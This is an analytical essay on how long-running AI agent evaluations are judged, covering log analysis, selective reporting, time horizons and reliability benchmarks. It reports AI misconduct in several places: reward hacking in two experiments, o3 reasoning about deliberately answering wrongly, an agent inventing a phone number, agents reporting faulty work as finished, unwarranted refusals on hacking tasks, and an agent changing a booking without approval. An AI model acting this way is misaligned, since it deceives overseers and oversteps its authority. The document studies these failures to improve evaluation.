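*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation in an agent's behavior from uncertainty about its score, because more runs reduce only the uncertainty. If an agent succeeds half the time, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of its success rate, but the result of the next run will be just as hard to predict.

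### Human help, makers' reports and missing failures

Unless the agent did the work itself, one success doesn't show that it can do the task. Recording every intervention helps readers judge this, but someone still has to decide which ones count against the agent, as with the crash during the App Store run. A count of interventions also omits help given before the run. Carlini's test suites, for example, probably contributed more to the compiler than a few corrections during the run would have.

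Also running the agent without help gives stronger evidence of whether the help mattered. The unaided runs by Papailiopoulos and collaborators, for example, suggest that guidance mattered, but they don't show which part of it did.

If the only report comes from the people who ran the experiment, outsiders need something to check. Published code lets them test the product, as they did with the compiler, and logs can show how much people helped, which the code doesn't. Kapoor and colleagues point out that publishing logs lets others check the analysis and add their own, although it doesn't make a run repeatable. They also want AI developers to give outside evaluators early access to models, and legal protection when a safety test would break the terms of service.

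These remedies have limits. Some logs have to stay private for a time, as in the TabPFN run, and outside judges may have a stake in the result, as the graders of the CRUX papers did.

Unpublished failures are harder to deal with. Suppose twenty teams each run an agent once on a task it completes 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one team succeeds, and that team can honestly report one success in one run. Readers who never hear about the other nineteen runs will think the agent is far more capable than it is. Announcing the task and the number of runs in advance would help, if the team then reported every run.

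Even a careful team may struggle to say what counts as a run. Kirgis and colleagues list five runs, but they also tried GPT-5.3 Codex in an early pilot and dropped it because it could not use OpenClaw effectively. Picking the best model after a pilot would make a success look more typical than it was. Here the chosen model failed, so the selection makes the negative result more convincing.

### Reading logs that are too long to read

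Nobody can closely read a log of hundreds of millions of tokens. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to combine human reading with automatic searches. Its example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges on which the agents had done worse than expected.

1. They defined the purpose, which was to find out whether the low scores were valid.
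2. They put the logs in a database and removed incomplete runs, which left 1,247 logs from four models.
3. They read a sample. Some agents had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others.
4. They narrowed the question to whether refusals were causing the failures.
5. They built a scanner, an automatic check for a particular pattern. Theirs was a language model with definitions of four categories, ranging from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal.
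6. They compared the scanner's labels with a researcher's, and 99% matched. They also noticed that some agents gave up by declaring a challenge unsolvable, so they added this to the definition of an indirect refusal.
7. They used the results to count refusals by each model. An evaluator could also rerun the affected challenges.

The 99% may not hold for other questions, because a refusal is easier to recognise than, say, subtle cheating. Dubois and colleagues also checked the revised scanner against the same labelled logs that had prompted the revision, but a fresh set would have been a fairer test. Scanners tend to miss things in the middle of a long log and sometimes report things that aren't there. The usual remedies are to split the log into pieces and make the scanner cite the relevant lines. Nobody has established how quickly accuracy falls as logs get longer.

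Proving that something happened is much easier than proving that it didn't. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that a few confirmed incidents may be enough for a safety analysis. The CRUX team needed only one passage to prove that the agent had made up a phone number. The team's finding of no significant reward hacking in the research runs is harder to establish.

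Suppose a log has 100,000 passages and a scanner wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People would have to check about 1,000 false alarms, which is tedious but possible. To look for cases the scanner missed, they could read a random sample of the unflagged passages. If they read 300 and found none, up to about 1% of the other unflagged passages, or nearly 1,000, could still be missed cases.

Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer service benchmark, and found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had reduced the measured rate at which agents succeeded five times in a row by nearly 50%.

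Readers of logs have biases too, and the CRUX team acknowledges that it may have noticed the failures it expected more readily than others. Having people label the logs without knowing the expected result would reduce this risk, as would publishing the logs for sceptics to read.

### When the agent knows it is a test

The CRUX team told its agents about the evaluations partly because it thinks hiding a test from a capable model is becoming futile. The team publishes its plans, so an agent could come across them online. Small clues can also give a test away. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, included a file path containing the word "benchmark".

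Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness matters less for tests of ability than for tests of good behavior. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested. The argument is convincing for successes but not for failures, because a model can fail on purpose. The log analysis paper cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it would be penalized for doing too well.

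The agents in the CRUX research runs seem unlikely to have failed deliberately, since they repeatedly revised their papers to get a better verdict. The team also found that the agents reported their results honestly, but an agent that knows it is being graded may be more careful than one doing ordinary work.

A comparison with logs from real use would help, as Dubois and colleagues recommend. Searching for words such as "test" or "scenario" also helps, but it finds only cases in which the model's output mentions that it might be in a test.

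### An internet that may hold the answer

Agents with internet access sometimes find an answer instead of working it out. The log analysis paper lists agents that found blog posts with solutions to hacking challenges, and others that went to the website hosting a benchmark's data. Shadow evaluations avoid this by using an unpublished question, but this works only for a while. The Personas study has since been published, so a newer agent could look up its findings.

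Evaluators can cut off the agent's internet access, as Carlini did. This makes the test less like real work, and the model may still reproduce a solution from its training data.

Publishing logs makes the problem worse. A future agent could learn from the released logs of the App Store run how another agent got through Apple's process. Anyone who repeats the evaluation with a newer model will have to check whether the model has seen those logs, or something based on them, because they could account for a better result even if the model itself is no better.

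### The six recommendations and who followed them

Kapoor and colleagues describe their six recommendations as preliminary. The recommendations came out after the ten surveyed evaluations had begun, so the table shows what evaluators were doing without them.

| Recommendation | Surveyed evaluations that followed it, at least partly | Main gaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the construct and what a success would imply | Karpathy used a fixed score. Ho asked whether he would use the result himself. | Readers of the compiler and browser reports disagreed about whether the test was of long independent work or of usable software. |
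| Document when, why and how people intervened | Papailiopoulos and collaborators separated unaided from guided attempts. Carlini and Ho described their help. | Few explained which interventions counted against the agent. |
| Analyze and release logs | AI Village opened its transcripts to researchers and searched 109,000 summaries for deception. | Anthropic and Cursor released code for the compiler and browser, which is not a record of the agents' reasoning. |
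| Monitor the agent live | People approved AI Village's messages and Project Vend's purchases. Ho watched his agents work. | This depended on people's attention, which is hard to sustain for weeks. |
| Rehearse | Carlini's attempts with older models and Lin's earlier designs served a similar purpose. | Neither was a dry run of the final set-up. |
| Report cost | Carlini gave dollars and tokens, and Faulkner gave dollars. | Claude Plays Pokémon and Project Vend disclosed no costs. |

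None of the ten evaluations clearly followed all six. AI Village did best on logs and Carlini on cost. OpenAI's design tool evaluation, which was reported in little detail, apparently followed the fewest.

CRUX followed most of them in its first evaluation, but checked on the agent only once a day. In the second, the lead agent checked its subagents' work, but the team found the exposed access token through its own log analysis.

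In 2026, agents under test reached real outside systems, and in one case no system caught this in real time, according to the software vendor Prefactor. This has made live monitoring more urgent. But monitors also make mistakes, so requiring approval before actions that could do serious harm is safer than relying on an alarm afterwards.

A team that keeps adjusting the scaffold while rehearsing on the same task may also end up with one that works only on that task. Kirgis and colleagues tried to avoid this by making only changes that would apply to machine-learning research in general.

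The six recommendations don't include repeating the run or publishing a list of failed attempts, which are the most direct remedies for a small sample and for selective reporting. Repetition would sometimes be affordable. With half-hourly checks, the CRUX team could have submitted five apps for what it spent on one. Five approvals would have shown a success rate above 50%. But the extra submissions would have given Apple's reviewers four more test apps, and the team had tried to avoid burdening them in its dry runs.

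## The evaluations side by side

Four of the evaluations in the table below, all from early 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6: the C compiler, vinext, the App Store run and Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment. Differences between them must therefore come from something other than the model. Results from different periods are harder to compare, and later models may have overcome limits found in the 2025 evaluations.

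Costs cover model use only. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention no release of logs.

| Evaluation and who ran it | Model and date | Length | Human role | Who judged it | Public logs | Cost | Main ability shown | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Early 2025* | | | | | | | | |
| Claude Plays Pokémon, Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Weeks | Set-up | Anthropic and viewers | Livestream | Undisclosed | Handled menus and battles | Nearly 80 hours stuck in one cave |
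| Project Vend, first phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7, spring 2025 | About a month | Restocked the shop, posed as wholesalers | Anthropic, partly by the balance | None reported | Undisclosed | Found unusual goods | Sold at a loss |
| AI Village's first charity drive, AI Digest | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other agents, April–May 2025 | Weeks | Viewers helped in the chat | AI Digest, partly by money raised | Transcripts open to researchers | About $50,000 a year for the whole Village | Raised $1,984 | Relied on viewers for help and donations |
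| *Late 2025* | | | | | | | | |
| Project Vend, second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Months | Approved purchases, reversed mistakes | Anthropic and visiting journalists | None reported | Undisclosed | Made a profit in most weeks | Believed forged documents |
| *Early 2026* | | | | | | | | |
| Browser, Cursor | Mostly GPT-5.2, January | About a week | Rewrote instructions between runs | Cursor, then outside programmers | Code only | Undisclosed; outside estimate of $10,000–50,000 is probably far too low | Displayed real websites | Code hard to maintain |
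| C compiler, Carlini at Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, February | Two weeks | Wrote tests, adjusted the set-up | Carlini, then outside programmers | Code only | About $20,000 | Compiled Linux | New features broke old ones |
| Design tool, OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, February | 25 hours | Set-up | OpenAI | None reported | About $200 | Worked coherently for a day | Quality unknown |
| vinext, Cloudflare | Claude Opus 4.6, February | About a week | Worked with the agent throughout | Cloudflare, then outside readers | Code only | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of Next.js functions | Security gaps |
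| Office tasks, Ho at Epoch AI | Claude Opus 4.5 and others, February | Up to an hour each | Comments and restarts | Ho | None reported | Subscription, $20–200 a month | Built a working web page | Nothing Ho would use |
| Transformer as a computer, Papailiopoulos and collaborators | Claude Code and Codex, models undisclosed, March | Hours to days | None, or guidance | The experimenters | None reported | Subscription, $20–200 a month | Succeeded with guidance | Reward hacking without it |
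| Autoresearch, Karpathy | Undisclosed, March | Two days | Set-up, then tests on a larger model | A program, then Karpathy | Code only | Under $100, perhaps for one night | Cut training time by 11% | Small changes to a known design |
| App Store run, Kapoor and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, published April | Ten days | Five interventions | Apple, then the CRUX team | Yes | About $1,000 | Published an app | Invented a phone number |
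| Weak-to-strong research, Anthropic | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, published April | Five days | Gave starting ideas, blocked hacks | A program | None reported | About $18,000 | Far outscored two researchers | Hacked the score; no clear gain on a commercial model |
| *Mid to late 2026* | | | | | | | | |
| AI Village's second event, AI Digest | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others, June | Under a week | Organiser booked the venue and helped run the evening | AI Digest, partly by attendance | Transcripts open to researchers | Undisclosed | Attracted 15 guests | Missed a cue, misread the camera |
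| Research papers, Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, paper dated August | Six days | Fixed a bug, extended the deadline, asked for a rewrite | Authors of the human papers | One of two graded runs | About $2,200 for both | Did the engineering | Experts rejected both papers |
| Andon Market, Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April, Fable 5.2 by December | Since April | Staff ran the shop floor, founders handled legal matters | Andon Labs and visiting journalists | None reported | Undisclosed | Hired staff, chose stock | Still losing money in autumn |

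### Long work and quick feedback

Agents did most of their longest productive work where a test or score quickly showed whether a change had helped. This could be because the feedback guides the agent during the run, or because developers have already trained the model on tasks with similar feedback. There is some evidence for both. Carlini's sixteen agents kept overwriting each other's work on the Linux kernel until he wrote a better test, with no change to the model. As for training, Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where programs can easily check answers.

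Not all feedback works this well. A shop's balance changes slowly and for many reasons, so an agent can't tell from it which decision was wrong. The agents writing research papers got detailed and mostly justified criticism from AI reviewers, but they responded by narrowing their claims. The reviewers identified what was wrong, but not which new experiment would fix it.

Two long runs are at best weak evidence that agents can do without such tests, because the quality of OpenAI's design tool is unknown and the App Store agent spent nearly all of its ten days waiting.

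### Which weaknesses have lasted?

Agents struggled with graphical interfaces in Claude Plays Pokémon and AI Village in 2025, and Ho's agents did a year later. Kapoor and colleagues put the time most children need for the whole Pokémon game at about 25 hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent more than three times that long in the cave alone. But the App Store agent got through Apple's forms at around the time Ho's agents failed to copy an article. Its ability to switch between the command line and the screen probably helped. By late 2026 the best models scored 98% on browser-based office work, so this weakness has largely disappeared in familiar programs.

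Agents' poor judgment of their own work has lasted longer. It was common in *Into the Unknown*, the test with 135 research papers, and even the strong office agents of late 2026 usually reported faulty work as finished. The CRUX research agents are a partial exception. They could tell that their work was inadequate, because their reviewing subagents kept rejecting their papers, but they didn't find a better approach.

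It is harder to say whether agents have become better at resisting manipulation, because few of these evaluations tested it. The shops show that agents could be manipulated, but the other projects provide almost no evidence either way. Nobody was trying to trick the agents that wrote the compiler or the research papers, for example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave goods away in a newsroom, and Vendo, Fortune's purchasing agent, rejected a forged letter, but they faced very different attacks, so the difference in results doesn't show that agents have improved.

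### When agents gamed the score

Agents hacked the reward in the transformer project and the weak-to-strong experiment. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the research papers, and Prime Intellect found none in its offline contest to train a small model.

Much of this difference arose because the weak-to-strong agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, whereas the research agents had no score to raise. Prime Intellect had closed the loopholes that models exploited in earlier runs, but it had also changed the models, so the new rules may not fully explain the improvement.

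Agents don't always game tests when they have the opportunity. The agents that built the compiler had plenty of tests to game, but Regehr's checks with random programs suggest that they mostly wrote a real compiler. Perhaps their tests were so varied that writing a real compiler was easier than faking one.

### Task, model, scaffold or human help?

Most rows differ in several ways at once. A few comparisons change only one thing, or nearly so:

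| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 and its scaffold, in Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark | Passed 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks and 8.3% at car insurance tasks |
| Model | Goal and general scaffold, in AI Village | Claude Opus 4.5 built 18 museum exhibits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built 8 |
| Scaffold | Model and tasks, in ShellBench | Scores could differ by nearly 10 percentage points |
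| Human help | Claude Code and the goal, in the transformer project | Failed alone, succeeded with guidance |

The task made the largest measurable difference, but these comparisons use different scales, and benchmark designers choose how much their tasks differ. A change of model can also determine whether an agent succeeds. The compiler Carlini got from Opus 4.6 built Linux, whereas the one he got from Opus 4.5 couldn't compile any large real program.

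Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their research questions with a different model and scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original scaffold (OpenClaw) or model (Opus 4.8) is unlikely to have been the main cause. The task was difficult for both models, but one repeat can't show whether a newer model would also fail.

Opus 4.6's insurance score is poor evidence that models of its generation couldn't handle insurance work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a close relative, passed 54.4% of the same attempts, so Opus 4.6 may have had a specific problem with these tools or rules.

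### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's time horizon puts many tasks, mostly in software, on one scale by timing how long they take skilled people. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's original paper (2025) used two existing task collections and 66 new shorter tasks. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

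A 27-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours. The agent may finish such tasks much faster than a person, and the figure doesn't mean that it can work unattended for 27 hours.

The compiler seems to far exceed this limit, since a person would need months to write one. But Carlini's tests divided the job into small pieces, and sixteen agents could keep trying until each piece worked. His result is the best outcome on one well-prepared project, while a time horizon describes typical success across many tasks.

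Agents look less capable at office work. Ho's agents failed at a transfer job that takes him about two hours. Epoch AI has since tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. These models are far newer than Ho's, so the gap between completing checkable tasks and producing usable office work has persisted after the early trouble with clicking ended.

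METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both results are consistent with the rejected CRUX papers, whose agents could run experiments but didn't know which were worth running.

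The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

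Tasks don't always get harder by the same amount each time the human time they take is multiplied by the same factor, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple, so this objection mainly affects the early part of the trend.

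Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes how far the measure applies to real work. He compares estimated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, he derives the estimates from the models' scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index rather than from METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap still agrees with Epoch AI's office tests.

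### Would anyone merge the code?

The outside tests of the compiler and browser found faults that their makers' checks had missed. METR (2026) investigated the same problem on a larger scale with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software and automatic tests grade the fixes. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that they would have refused to merge about half of the changes that passed the tests. On this evidence, an agent that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce a change that a maintainer would accept for about 30% of tasks.

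Untidy style was one reason for the rejections, but many of the rejected changes contained functional errors, as the compiler did, and some did not solve the original problem.

METR doesn't present the result as a basic limit on what agents can do, because the agents couldn't respond to a maintainer's comments. Regehr's experiment supports that caution, since an agent repaired the compiler bugs he found when given short examples of what had gone wrong. METR's study also used changes from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, so it doesn't justify halving a late-2026 model's score. Automatic tests can even make a score too low. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real projects may accept only one solution and reject others that work.

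### More capable, but not much more reliable

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Narayanan and other members of the CRUX team, evaluated fifteen models on two benchmarks. It used twelve measures of four qualities: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, fails predictably, and avoids severe errors. The researchers found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

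Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that over 24 months of model development, reliability improved moderately in highly structured settings and barely at all on open-ended tasks. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, and their token use varied widely, so the cost of one run is an unreliable guide to the cost of the next. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their average accuracy, but it did not become consistently better at distinguishing the tasks they would get right from those they would get wrong. The research and office agents that accepted their own faulty work had a similar problem.

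This seems to conflict with Project Vend, where losses became rare, and with AI Village, where later models stayed on task much better. But both teams were also changing the set-up, and Anthropic considered a required check of costs one of its most useful changes. Such a procedure can make a business more reliable even if the model still makes mistakes. The Princeton study shares authors with both CRUX evaluations, so it isn't fully independent support for their conclusions.

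ThinkingBox measures reliability more directly. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 507 tasks such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools to change a company's records. Programs then check the records, and a single wrong, missing or extra change fails the attempt. Each model tries each task 20 times.

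Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of its attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. It seems dependable on those tasks, but it passed only about 36% of its attempts at the rest. Kimi K3 was not far behind on average, passing 57.4% of its attempts, but it completed only 17.6% of the tasks every time. For a company choosing between them, the difference in how many tasks they complete every time may matter much more than the difference in their averages.

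The small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time. An evaluator could truthfully report the first figure to show what is possible. Most open-world successes are similar evidence that an agent can complete a task, but they don't show how reliably it would do so.

Newer models were not always better. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.3% of its attempts, compared with 65.4% for the older GPT-5.4. In 97% of Astra's failures, the main fault was in its use of tools, which includes failing to recover after an error or an unsuccessful search. Agents in the software and research projects often recovered well from such problems. One likely reason is that a programmer can usually undo a bad change and run the tests again, whereas an unauthorised refund in ThinkingBox counts as a failure.

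Microsoft has also used these checks for training. In one task, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a different room, which requires a manager's approval. Qwen made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking alone all 20 times, according to Microsoft's follow-up post, *ThinkingBox* (2026). The number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107, but it still failed at least once on nearly four out of five. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the 10.9% in Li and colleagues' paper would be about 55 tasks rather than 38.
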